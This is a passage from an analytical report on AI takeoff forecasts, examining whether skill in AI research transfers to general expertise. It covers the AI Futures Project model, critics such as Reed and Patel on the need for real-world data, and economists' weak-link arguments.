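The last step includes the move from AI research to everything else. Human researchers would need 95 years for it, and AI would take about two months. The 80% intervals are very wide, running from 2.4 years to a million years for the human-only time and from 0.01 years to more than a century for the calendar time. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the upper end of the human-only range is probably too high.

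The multipliers rest partly on small surveys. To get from 25 to 250, for example, the forecasters asked eight acquaintances who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best researcher rather than its median one. For research taste alone, the median answer was 3.25 times. A SIAR is two such steps above a SAR, and 3.25 squared is about 10, so they multiplied 25 by 10. They reached 2,000 by extending the same reasoning and lowering the result slightly.

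### Where the 95 years come from

The times people alone would need for the last two steps come from a rule of diminishing returns, in which each fixed gain in ability multiplies the total research effort required. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that AI reaches the level of the median company researcher after about 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 rate, and that people would need another 5 years to raise it to a SAR. Total effort grows from 10 to 15 years' worth, a factor of 1.5.

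The step from SAR to SIAR is twice as large by definition, so the forecast applies the factor of 1.5 twice, which gives 2.25. Multiplying 15 by 2.25 gives 33.75 years of total effort, about 19 more than the original 15. The forecast then uses the SAR-to-SIAR step as the unit for measuring the next one.

In the LessWrong discussion, a co-author explained how he estimated the gap between SIAR and ASI. He allotted 0.75 of a jump to the change of comparison group, because the median professional in a whole field is less capable than the median researcher at a leading AI company, and another 0.5 to becoming as good at all cognitive tasks as at AI research. He raised the total of 1.25 jumps to 1.5 because he expected returns to research to fall. The forecast gives the gap an 80% interval of 0.3 to 7.5 jumps.

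The half jump is the entire transfer assumption. The forecast's argument for it is that many AI research skills will transfer once an AI is extremely good at AI research, so the AI won't need to be much more capable to generalise, especially if it trains in environments designed to teach general skills.

The forecast treats the earlier and much smaller step from coder to researcher far more carefully. Kokotajlo and Lifland give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher or nearly one, a 55% chance that it lacks some skills because its training environments didn't teach them, and a 30% chance that closing the gap requires new science. The same questions apply to chemistry, management and law, but the forecast doesn't work through them. Lifland tells AXRP that the human-only times were rougher estimates than the multipliers, and that the method's biggest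 weakness is that it's hard to know how to ask anyone about those times.

### What a larger breadth step would change

Given its own numbers, the forecast is surprisingly robust to an error in the half jump. The arithmetic below is this report's own, and it uses Kokotajlo and Lifland's point values instead of their full simulation.

Starting from 33.75 years of total effort, crossing j jumps takes

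human-only years = 33.75 × (2.25^j − 1)

For 1.5 jumps this gives about 80 years, a little below the simulated median of 95. If the multiplier rises exponentially from 250 to 2,000 during the step, the average speed-up is about 594. Dividing 95 years by 594 gives the forecast's 0.16 calendar years, so the shortcut matches the simulation well.

| Size of the breadth part | Total jumps | Human-only years | Calendar time |
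|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 42 | 0.07 years |
| Half a jump, as in the forecast | 1.5 | 80 | 0.13 years |
| Four times larger | 3 | 351 | 0.6 years |
| Ten times larger | 6 | about 4,300 | 7.3 years |

On these numbers, the transition from AI research to all other cognitive work adds about three weeks. If the breadth part were four times larger, human researchers would need about 351 years, but AI would still finish in about seven months. But because the human-only time grows exponentially with the number of jumps, a breadth part ten times larger would add more than seven years. Still, if Kokotajlo and Lifland underestimated the gap by a factor of two or three, the forecast would not change much.

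The multipliers matter more over that range. If the multiplier stayed at 25, the level of a superhuman AI researcher, 80 human-only years would take 3.2 calendar years and 351 would take 14. Greenblatt thinks the multipliers are too high and the human-only times somewhat too long. On balance, he expects a somewhat slower takeoff, with a substantial chance of a much slower one.

These calculations all assume that faster software research can supply the missing breadth. Suppose that becoming expert in some field takes two years of data from real use, and that nothing can speed up the collection. The last step would then take about 2.16 years instead of 0.16. The delay would add little to the 95 years a human team already needed, but in those two years AI working at the forecast's speeds could do software research that would take humans alone nearly 1,200 years.

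A company could reduce the delay by gathering the data before its AI became a SIAR, and many companies already have AI working in other fields. Early data helps less if the important lessons are about mistakes that only the newer system makes. Either way, the forecast depends mainly on the assumption that no large part of general expertise requires waiting for events outside the computer, and less on the size of the half jump.

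### The exchange on LessWrong

One commenter on the LessWrong post called the transfer step "under-argued relative to how important it seems to be for the conclusion", and wondered why people who argue for an imminent intelligence explosion generally say so little about it. A co-author agreed that the supplement hadn't justified the step thoroughly, and said this was because they hadn't got around to it.

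He briefly gave two reasons. First, becoming fully superhuman at work that takes long-horizon agency in many different situations seems to require skills that carry over well. Second, once AI learns from data more efficiently than people do, it can pick up the knowledge for a new field very quickly. Both reasons are plausible, but the discussion includes no measurements of either. The second also assumes that a research programme will succeed in making AI that efficient.

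The post's broader objection is that developing AI models involves many different activities, including collecting and cleaning data, designing evaluations and managing training runs. Multipliers as high as 2,000 are possible only if AI speeds up nearly all of them. In the post's example, there are 200 activities, each making up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI does not speed up ten of them, at least 1% of the work stays slow, and Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to 100 times.

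Greenblatt replied that the objection rests on a misreading of the milestones. A SAR can do everything the best human researchers do, including whatever would otherwise be the bottleneck, and 30 times faster. Even if it were no better than a person at those ten activities, its speed would raise the cap from 100 to 3,000. He thought a shortage of computing power for experiments was the objection worth raising.

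The critic answered that speed is useless if AI can't do the activity competently, and that many fast agents might be worth very little if they choose experiments badly. Greenblatt said that such agents would not be a SAR. He suggested that the critic was really objecting to how soon a SAR would follow a superhuman coder, or to how much a superhuman coder would speed up research. The critic agreed that this was a fairly good description, and said his statements about Amdahl's law came mainly from misunderstanding the milestones.

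Greenblatt is right about the definition, but if a SAR must be good at nearly every kind of work that contributes to better AI, an AI needs much of the general ability before it reaches the SAR milestone. The four human-only years between coder and researcher then have to include the time needed to develop that ability. A narrower definition makes the milestone easier to reach but leaves more to learn afterwards. Forecasters can count the time needed for this breadth before or after the milestone, but they have to count it exactly once.

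The exchange also showed that the forecast's definition of research excludes data collection. One author said that the milestones cover what researchers and engineers at AI companies currently do to improve AI research ability. He thought that data collection was the main activity outside that list and should be treated separately. This is a reasonable way to keep a model of algorithms simple, but it becomes a problem in the last step, where data from other professions may be what the system lacks.

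Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* extends this objection. It reports Lifland's argument that AI will have to learn fuzzy judgement to handle large coding projects, such as deciding how to approach them or noticing when it is on the wrong track, and that this judgement will carry over to more subjective jobs. If the judgement is hard to learn from coding, or doesn't generalise, AI research becomes harder to automate and other fields need further work afterwards. The essay adds that the pace of *AI 2027* leaves almost no time for customer feedback or expert contributions, so AI would have to become superhuman at business strategy without much opportunity to run a business.

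### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier models with a single three-stage model that covers both the arrival of automated coding and what follows.

In the first stage, AI learns to automate coding. The group extends METR's time-horizon trend and adjusts it for changes in computing power, staff and AI's own contribution to research. The stage ends with an automated coder (AC), which can replace a company's whole coding staff. The second stage tracks research taste until AI reaches the level of a SAR, which no longer has to be 30 times faster and more numerous than human researchers. In the third stage, AI improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. Whether progress accelerates in this stage depends mainly on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find.

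The model simulates two skills, coding and research taste. It then converts the result into a measure of general ability, which it uses to forecast the dates of two further milestones.

- **Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** matches or beats the leading human specialists at nearly every kind of cognitive work. To qualify, it must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States fully if someone placed it in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare.
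- **ASI** must do the same at a much higher level, where its lead over the best person is twice the best person's lead over the median professional.

TED-AI must be able to do any 10% of those jobs using half of the country's computing power for AI. It doesn't need to do all of them at once, since there may not be enough chips.

The three months of preparation make these milestones partly a test of learning speed. A system could know nothing about insurance claims on the first day and still qualify if it could master the work within three months. This is a fair way to define general ability, and it fits the argument that a fast learner doesn't need every skill in advance. It is also a demanding standard. If more than 5% of remote jobs required experience that took AI longer than three months to gain, a system without that experience would not count as TED-AI, however well it did AI research.

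AI Futures Project calls the translation from research ability to general ability "very rough". A forecaster can treat the model's dates for an automated coder as an extrapolation from measurements, although it involves plenty of judgement. The dates for TED-AI and ASI depend on that same judgement and also on the translation, which isn't based on a comparable trend. Kokotajlo says he doesn't trust the model very much on when automated coding will arrive, and trusts it even less on the speed of takeoff.

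The model also implicitly treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms. The two might keep pace for years while people do the research. But if automated researchers made algorithms improve 50 times faster, useful data would have to improve 50 times faster too. Automated researchers might manage that for mathematics, where they can generate problems and check proofs. It is much less believable for data on the long-term results of business decisions. Lifland lists data as a possible bottleneck and guesses that including it would make his forecast dates slightly later.

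The model also leaves out automated hardware research, automated chip production and the automation of the wider economy. Lifland thinks including them would make takeoff faster, because they might have a substantial effect within even a year. Mainly for this reason, he raised the chance of getting from an automated coder to ASI within three years from the model's 43% to 60%. He raised the chance of a takeoff of less than a year only from 26% to 30%.

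With Lifland's median settings, better research taste alone does not produce an explosion, and each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes 20% longer than the one before. The doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations. In the 2025 forecast, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder is also roughly three to five years later than before. Much of that change came from correcting an assumption in the older model. Lifland told AXRP that the model had assumed AI that doubled research productivity would double the pace of progress indefinitely, even though discoveries get harder to make.

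### The revisions of 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's shifted by a similar amount.

In a post for AI Futures Project, Lifland described where he and Kokotajlo still disagreed. Kokotajlo's median assumption was that an automated coder needs a time horizon of one year at an 80% success rate, while Lifland's was 125 years. Lifland attributed the difference partly to Kokotajlo's view that an automated coder doesn't need to be as reliable. For the period after automated coding, they disagreed mainly about how quickly AI improves at research taste as effective compute grows. Kokotajlo set this parameter at 3.0 and Lifland at 2.1. Replacing Kokotajlo's figure with Lifland's, with everything else the same, lengthened the time from an automated coder to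 ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years.

Neither of these disagreements is about transfer, but forecasters can differ in opposite directions on when automated coding and general ability will arrive. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) expected an automated coder a little earlier than Lifland did and TED-AI a little later.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Its existing measure, time horizons, had become a poor guide, partly because nobody could say what horizon an automated coder needs. The group also began to simulate the training run that each new generation of AI requires, which made the forecast takeoff somewhat slower. Lifland raised his research-taste parameter from 2.1 to 2.3 after seeing results from a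 forthcoming evaluation, which made it faster.

The group also compared events with *AI 2027* and judged that progress was about 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. The comparison covers the part of the scenario before AI takes over AI research, so it gives no direct evidence about the transfer step.

A third forecaster, Brendan, adjusted the model's output for two things it leaves out. He allowed for faster production of computing power by capping the time from an automated coder to TED-AI in some simulations. He also gave a 25% chance that unmodelled sequential steps would make that period last at least six months. The group's forecasts are now conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so they don't allow for governments or companies deciding to slow down.

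The main changes in August left the rough conversion from research ability to general ability in place. The new measures make it easier to estimate the date of automated coding, but the dates for TED-AI and ASI still depend on a judgement about how much else a very good AI researcher could do after three months of preparation.

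## The view that each skill needs practice in the world

In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, AI reaches superintelligence without waiting for anything outside the company's computers. Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, which studies AI governance, thinks it would have to wait. In a May 2026 essay, he argues that nobody gets good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that only slow, laborious work in the real world provides that supply. He thinks AI could take over all AI research and still be unable to cure Alzheimer's disease, design a mosquito-sized killer drone or manage a Fortune 500 company.

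### Reed's argument

1. **Skill needs practice.** Models become good at what their training lets them practise.
2. **For most work, AI companies lack the data to practise on.** The internet holds descriptions of the work and advice about it, but few records of anyone doing it.
3. **Learning more from each example doesn't help** where there are no relevant examples.
4. **Simulations can't fill the gap.** Automated researchers can't score success at work they don't yet understand.
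5. **Some of the information doesn't exist yet.** It appears only when customers and rivals respond to what the AI does.

Reed concludes that AI improving by itself in a data centre would do better and better on its own tests but then fail outside the data centre. He calls this a Goodhart singularity, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. He still expects superintelligence eventually and doubts that the world will look normal in 50 years. He also tells readers to discount his argument somewhat, because he would welcome its conclusion.

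Reed credits earlier versions of the argument to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and to a series of tweets by Herbie Bradley. Bradley objects to treating an AI company as "a black box separate from the world" in which AI can improve without outside help.

### Skills that arrive one at a time

Reed's evidence for the first step is that current models have uneven abilities. He writes that a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but be nowhere near able to practise law, and can still lose at tic-tac-toe. He also points to how companies add new abilities. By his account, Mechanize, which builds training environments, says one engineer spends a week on each environment to fix a single failure in a leading model. This work would be unnecessary if models acquired all these skills together.

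Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, starts from the same observation, that AI companies pay for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. He adds that a company wouldn't need to teach its models a consultant's PowerPoint skills to automate AI research.

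A company might simply want to sell a model that handles spreadsheets this year. Teaching a skill once is also more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools, but he thinks most jobs depend on too many local skills for the method to work. He describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel replies that no laboratory would think it worthwhile to build a training pipeline for its own way of preparing slides, then another for the next small task.

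Mechanize doesn't seem to draw Reed's conclusion from its own work. Reed acknowledges in a footnote that the company apparently expects practice in many environments to produce general skill, as training on more text did for early language models. He is unconvinced, because AI companies have used this kind of training heavily for over a year and he has seen no compelling evidence that it produces general skill.

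In *State of play of AI progress*, a 2025 response to *AI 2027* published in Interconnects, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that test scores are poor evidence of transfer. Companies treat popular benchmarks as training goals and buy new data that look almost identical to the test questions. A steep rise in a score may therefore mean only that researchers worked on that kind of question. Lambert wrote that AI researchers solve fields when they focus on them, "not really by accident".

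But he also described how his team, while building a model called Tülu 3, accidentally found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions improved the model's mathematics and reasoning too. Skills sometimes carry over, so the first step is too strong if it means that every skill needs its own practice. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that developers can't yet predict when a skill will carry over.

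### Descriptions of work and records of it

To show how much AI's coding ability owes to existing data, Reed asks how far AI companies would have got with today's staff and computing power if the internet had never existed. He guesses that similar progress would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. For most other tasks, he says, the companies face that lack of data now. There are many books about running a company, but training on them is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Few records exist of what managers decided, what they knew at the time and what happened next.

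Code is Reed's main exception, because the text of a program is the product. But public code mostly shows finished programs and leaves out failed attempts. *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) quotes Mechanize as saying that free internet data was enough for language processing but not for reliable agents. Mechanize compares the problem to training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980. Models became much better coding agents anyway, partly because companies built environments where models could practise and programs could score the results. The shortage of records may therefore matter less than the lack of an easy way to tell good work from bad.

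Reed also acknowledges that AI companies are their own customers for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work, so they can collect their own records of it. His second step is most convincing where success depends on results far removed from any text. For example, he is fairly confident that no AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's war effort.

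### Learning from few examples

People often enter new fields with little data. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* cites a teenager who learns to drive in about 20 hours, using a tiny fraction of the data that Waymo's self-driving cars needed. Davidson takes human learning as proof that AI could learn far more efficiently than it does now.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) gives the best version of this reply by distinguishing a trained network from the method used to train it. A network trained on chess can't play Go well, but the program AlphaZero learned both games with the same method. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, yet people can also learn string theory. If automated researchers invented a method that learns from few examples, it would probably work in jobs that played no part in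 its design.

Reed asks how researchers in a data centre could choose between learning methods without a varied set of real problems to try them on. Forethought suggests developing a method on coding and mathematics, then testing whether it can also learn World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software or an old government computer system. Researchers would keep the methods that passed and check them on a few real jobs.

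This answers much of Reed's objection, because the tasks are varied and most need no customers. But they give feedback almost at once, so they would be a weak test of learning from results that arrive years later or depend heavily on luck. Forethought's examples show that a method can work in a new field, but not that it can learn the field quickly. AlphaZero still had to play a huge number of games of both chess and Go.

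Patel doubts that automated researchers would find such a method. He considers it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. But designers don't need to have the ability they are trying to build, since people built machines to multiply twenty-digit numbers that they couldn't multiply in their heads.

The historical record is a better reason for doubt. Reed cites two writers who attribute most recent gains in training efficiency to better data rather than better algorithms. Forethought agrees that better data could explain a large part of the gains. It is unsure whether training from scratch will ever match human efficiency, but expects some combination of other routes to succeed, such as better learning within a session or artificial data based on real examples.

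A very efficient learner needs less practice but still needs some. The teenager spends those 20 hours driving, after about 16 years of seeing, moving around and riding in cars. Reed's third step is correct for a field with no data, but almost any job produces some data once someone starts doing it.

### The same shortage inside AI research

Reed told Transformer that the need for practice would also slow the automation of AI research. The work includes running computing clusters the size of small cities and coordinating dozens of research programmes, and much of the knowledge it requires isn't written down. He expects automated researchers to be especially weak at inventing new paradigms.

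Forethought partly agrees. It says a lack of data could delay the point at which AI matches people at AI research, particularly if skills learned by reinforcement learning continue to transfer poorly. After that point, it describes a "paradigm tax" on new methods. Current models learned current methods from millions of human-written tutorials, discussions and programs. A method newly invented by AI has no such literature, so AI might match people on existing techniques but fall behind them on its own inventions. It could write new teaching material, but that takes time and computing power. Better data also becomes harder to obtain once AI passes the best human experts, because companies can no longer copy it from people.

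Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. It argues that progress would still accelerate, because if every step takes 50% longer, each step is still shorter than the one before. That is true if the delay stays proportionally the same. At r = 1.2, a data problem that lengthened each successive doubling by 13% more than the one before would cancel the acceleration. Forethought gives reasons to expect a roughly constant proportional delay but has no measurements of it.

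In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert predicts more friction than this. He expects models to become central to AI development, but thinks that adding agents and computing power will bring more loss and repetition, making progress closer to linear than exponential. In 2025 he wrote that AI was not accelerating in the areas people measured. METR's later finding about Anthropic counts against that judgement, though only for easily checked tasks, where Lambert would expect AI to do best. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Mechanize co-founder Matthew Barnett also sees "data and compute bottlenecks" to recursive self-improvement.

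### Self-play and simulated work

Efficient learning reduces the amount of practice an AI needs, but games suggest that AI can sometimes learn a skill without any practice in the outside world. AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, without learning from human games. If a company could simulate a law firm or a hospital as well as AlphaZero could simulate chess, it could train an AI to do that work without real clients or patients.

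AlphaZero had the complete rules of chess, and those rules determine who has won. Lambert notes that the systems that most exceeded human performance trained in settings where the game was "the entire world". Mathematics with machine-checked proofs comes close to this, but driving does not. Transformer cites a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who found that self-driving cars improved through repeated trials, much as AlphaZero did, but took decades because safety and practical limits slowed each round.

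A simulated business also raises the problem of how to score performance. Reed imagines a future Claude model that tries to make its successor better at becoming President of the United States, guided only by a test of presidential skill. If the test rewards the wrong things, a better learner will get better at those. Software is easier to grade than politics, but Reed cites evidence that human maintainers would reject almost half of the code that automatic graders accept on one software test.

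Automated researchers could base their simulations on real records, but someone would still have to know what counts as success, and in many jobs people learn that partly from failures. Self-play and simulation therefore remove the need for real-world practice only where the simulation captures everything that matters.

An older, more extreme view leaves almost no time for real-world practice in any field. *Foom & Doom 1* describes scenarios, commonly discussed a decade or two ago, in which a small team's AI system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power.

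### Customers and rivals

Reed calls his fifth step more fundamental and more speculative than the others. He takes it from the economist Friedrich Hayek and notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier. Millions of people reveal what they want by what they buy, and that information doesn't exist until they choose, so even a perfect simulator would lack it.

Reed illustrates this with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes around twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and within five minutes the other players have made the plan useless. He expects much the same to happen to an AI that has just spent a year in a data centre.

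The example supports the first step better than the fifth. Experienced players don't know in advance what their opponents will do either, and they presumably do better than Reed because they have lost many games before. Human managers also can't know what their customers will choose. To outperform them, an AI only has to make better use of the information available to both. The fifth step describes a limit on what anyone can plan in advance, but it doesn't show that AI would be worse than people at adapting. It would be worse if people had useful experience of similar situations and the AI had only read about them, which is the first step again.

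### Learning on the job

An AI that adapts fast enough might not need the experience before its release. Current models adapt poorly because they keep little from one session to the next. Patel spent more than a hundred hours building AI tools for his podcast. He found that a model began to make good suggestions for an essay after he had rewritten the first few paragraphs, but lost that understanding when the session ended. He thinks written notes don't solve the problem. He imagines a series of saxophone students who each make one attempt and leave instructions for the next, and argues that no instructions would let a beginner play well on the first try.

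If companies solve this problem, Patel expects a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Like Kokotajlo, he imagines copies of a model working throughout the economy and pooling what they learn, so that one model in effect learns every job at once. He thinks it might quickly become superintelligent without further algorithmic progress. In June 2025, he gave a 50% chance that AI would learn white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed that the problem was a major bottleneck, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said there was some evidence to the contrary.

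In his December 2025 essay, Patel also predicts that companies will release weak versions first and take another 5 to 10 years to reach the human level. He thinks the first thousand AI consultants will learn a great deal from their work, the next thousand will learn less, and the millionth may learn almost nothing that the others haven't.

In Patel's explosion, AI still needs practice to gain skill, as Reed claims, but it practises after its release instead of before, and many copies do so at once. Reed and Patel therefore agree that deployment is necessary, but Patel gives a reason to expect it to build skill quickly once models can learn from it.

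### Buying the experience

A company could also pay to gather experience quickly. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in a given job recorded their screens and wore head cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from within four months. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

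Many firms would refuse to share their records, because those records give them their advantage. AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. Forethought suggests that an AI company could persuade a firm by offering more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in the AI company's shares, or by training a model that only that firm may use. Once one firm in an industry had accepted, its competitors would find it hard to refuse.

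Reed doubts that recordings would work so quickly. He told Transformer that even if every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wore a camera, explained the work aloud and answered the AI's questions, it would take months to collect enough data to begin. The first attempt would then fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would take more time. He thinks delays like these could add several years to a takeoff.

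Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for AI companies, reports a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. His company needs leading specialists in attacking AI systems, and there are few to hire. He says trying to build environments too quickly just produces "slop". Davidson is more optimistic. AI companies already spend billions a year on outside data, and he expects the market to solve the problem.

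Forethought's 300 years of recordings would consist of four-month pieces. These could show different projects at different stages, but they wouldn't show one worker completing a two-year project from start to finish. Because they record skilled people, they also wouldn't show how to recover from mistakes that only an AI would make. The recordings would probably be enough for routine work with quick results, and much less useful for strategy.

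Reed accepts that an AI company could build factories, hire workers and record them, or take over one industry after another. He thinks this supports his view, since the company would then be getting its data from the real economy at the economy's pace. Buying the data, like learning on the job, gets AI the practice sooner but does not show that AI could do without the practice.

### Adoption as a cause of capability

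Forecasters usually assume that a company builds a better model and other firms then adopt it, quickly or slowly. If Reed and Patel are right, adoption also improves later models, because the work that customers give one model provides practice for the next. Slow adoption would then delay the benefits of today's AI and make later AI less capable than it would otherwise be.

For this to happen, customers have to let the AI company train on their work, the records of that work have to include whether it succeeded, and the company needs a way to learn from those records. If a bank buys ten thousand subscriptions under a contract that forbids training, the sale brings in revenue but doesn't make the AI any better at banking.

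In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel considers how AI companies might respond if models learned mainly from customers. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it publicly in June. Those four months would then be lost learning time, so companies would feel pressure to release their best models sooner. They might subsidise customers who allow training and refuse their best models to those who don't. Patel also expects being ahead to become more valuable, because the best model would attract the most useful work. In December 2025 he had put more weight on rivals quickly copying any breakthrough.

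Old records may not be enough to keep the process going. The mix of tasks in the economy may change as AI takes some of them over, a point Reed credits to Bradley. Lambert makes a similar point about machines in the real world, where conditions change over time and a model may need constant retraining just to stay as good.

Reed concludes that firms and governments that hold data on real work have more bargaining power than they realise, which could matter especially in Europe, with its long record in science and industry. He also thinks policymakers may be paying too much attention to AI that companies use internally to do AI research. This second conclusion is weaker because an AI that excelled only at software could still be dangerous, for example by breaking into computers.

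Patel estimated in 2025 that if AI progress stopped, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thezvi replies that even models that can't learn on the job could transform the economy, because people would reorganise work around what the models can do.

### A model trained mainly on code and AI research

If Reed is right, a model trained mainly on code and AI research would be superb at both and do well on its makers' tests of other skills, but would disappoint when it had to run a business or design a weapon. Lambert thinks that training on familiar tasks is as likely to narrow a model's abilities as to produce something like scientific insight. Greenblatt's view implies that the model would also do well at running a business or designing a weapon, provided that it really could replace the best AI researchers.

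Forethought's prediction for the first day is close to Reed's. Forethought doesn't expect the trained network to be able to do most jobs immediately, because its developers will have chosen its training data to improve AI research. Poor early results in law or management would therefore be evidence against Greenblatt's view, but they wouldn't show whether Forethought or Reed is right.

Forethought and Reed differ about the following year. Forethought expects that the company's learning methods will need no more real experience of a job than a person does, and that competitive industries will supply that experience within months. Reed expects each field to need its own long period of use, failure and correction. Forethought's view implies that the real-world data needed to master a new field should fall sharply as automated research improves the learning methods, while Reed's implies that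 the tenth field should take nearly as much work as the first.

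## The view that the wider economy sets the pace

Reed and Patel think AI has to work in the wider economy to learn. Several economists and computer scientists think the wider economy would limit AI's effects even if AI didn't need this practice, though they expect very different outcomes. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect economic growth to become perhaps ten times faster than it is today, but only once AI has taken over ordinary work in most industries. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University compare AI to electricity and expect the transformation to take decades.

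### Where productivity growth comes from

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett argue that formal research and development (R&D) contributes less to growth than people assume. They note that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all single out scientific research as a main way AI will benefit the world.

US labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Around half of that came from capital deepening, which means more equipment and buildings for each worker. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points a year to private R&D, and Erdil and Barnett use a 2023 estimate by Fieldhouse and Mertens to attribute about another 0.2 points to public R&D. On these estimates, R&D accounts for roughly a fifth of the growth. Better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing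 knowledge explain much of the rest.

They conclude that AI will add more to the economy by doing ordinary work than by doing R&D. By their figures, 1% more labour raises US output by about 0.6%, around five times the effect of 1% more R&D. They accept that AI used only for R&D would still add at least a few percentage points to annual growth.

But their figures favour ordinary work only if AI workers are plentiful. The United States spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on R&D labour, so a modest number of AI workers could double the research workforce while barely changing the total. The table applies their two elasticities, 0.6 for labour and about 0.12 for R&D, to AI workforces of different sizes.

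| AI workforce, compared with all human labour | Extra output if all do ordinary work | Extra output if all do R&D |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 9% |
| 100% | 52% | 44% |
| 1,000% | 322% | 89% |

The R&D column overstates the gains from research, because it leaves out the laboratories and equipment that extra researchers would need and the years that discoveries take to reach production. Even so, it suggests that a small AI workforce might do more good in research and a very large one more elsewhere. Companies may put AI to ordinary work in either case because, as Erdil and Barnett point out, most of the benefit of R&D goes to people other than the firm that pays for it.

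### Whether AI research comes first

How much R&D has contributed to growth doesn't determine which jobs AI will take over first. Erdil and Barnett expect AI to take over research late because research needs so many different abilities, and they support this with data on what researchers do.

From O*NET, an occupational survey, they took 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that only six, including writing papers and applying for grants, require only abstract reasoning. Of the five most important tasks, only one is among those six. The others involve work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They found a similar pattern when they had the language model GPT-4.5 sort the tasks of 12 research occupations. They therefore expect several disruptive waves of job automation before AI transforms science, and they think public opinion about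 AI will have changed greatly by then.

Medical science is a poor guide to AI research, though, because AI researchers run their experiments on computers. Erdil and Barnett make a stronger argument when they list abilities that AI research also needs, such as coordinating with a team and staying on course through a very long project.

Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI research to be automated early because of the companies' incentives, the available data and the cognitive nature of the work. In their reply, they added that coding had been among the jobs most susceptible to automation so far. By August 2026, AI led about a quarter of Anthropic's R&D work, which supports their view of what AI companies would automate first. But people still supervised all of that work, and Erdil and Barnett's claim is about full automation. AI could do most of a researcher's job for years before it can do the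 last few tasks, and other occupations could catch up in the meantime.

The two pairs also disagree about whether AI research is a special case. Erdil and Barnett estimate that if research effort were the only input, a software intelligence explosion would be about as likely as not. They think it is unlikely in practice because AI research also needs experiments. They point out that programmers have automated parts of research for decades, with software libraries and more recently AI tools, but science has sped up only slightly. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast as before weakens this evidence, at least for AI research at one company.

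Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that the returns to AI research are much higher than others estimate. Their median figures imply an r of 4, compared with Davidson's 1.2. They think the usual method misses some algorithmic progress because it measures how much less computation today's algorithms need to match an old system. Measuring how much more computation the old algorithms would need to match today's system might give an enormous figure. They argue by analogy that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and never play as well as the best chess programs.

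The chess comparison is a good reason to think that efficiency figures understate some discoveries. It doesn't show how often automated researchers would make such discoveries, or how many experiments each would take.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also concede that most of AI's economic value may eventually come from outside R&D, but they expect automated research to produce the more capable systems that create it. The two pairs are partly answering different questions here. A small part of the economy could start the acceleration even if it accounted for little of the final gain.

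### Weak links

Erdil and Barnett doubt a software explosion because of complementarity, the idea that more thinking is worth little without more experiments. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, apply the same idea to the whole economy. Their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) describes production as a chain of tasks in which the weak links hold back the rest. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) gives the example of a computer that inverts matrices very quickly while people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

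Economists measure how easily more of one task makes up for less of another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is below 1, tasks are weak links. A standard equation for total output relative to its starting level is

output = (s₁x₁^ρ + s₂x₂^ρ + ...)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here s is each task's initial share of total costs, and x is the amount of the task done relative to the start. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and the equation has the same form as Amdahl's law.

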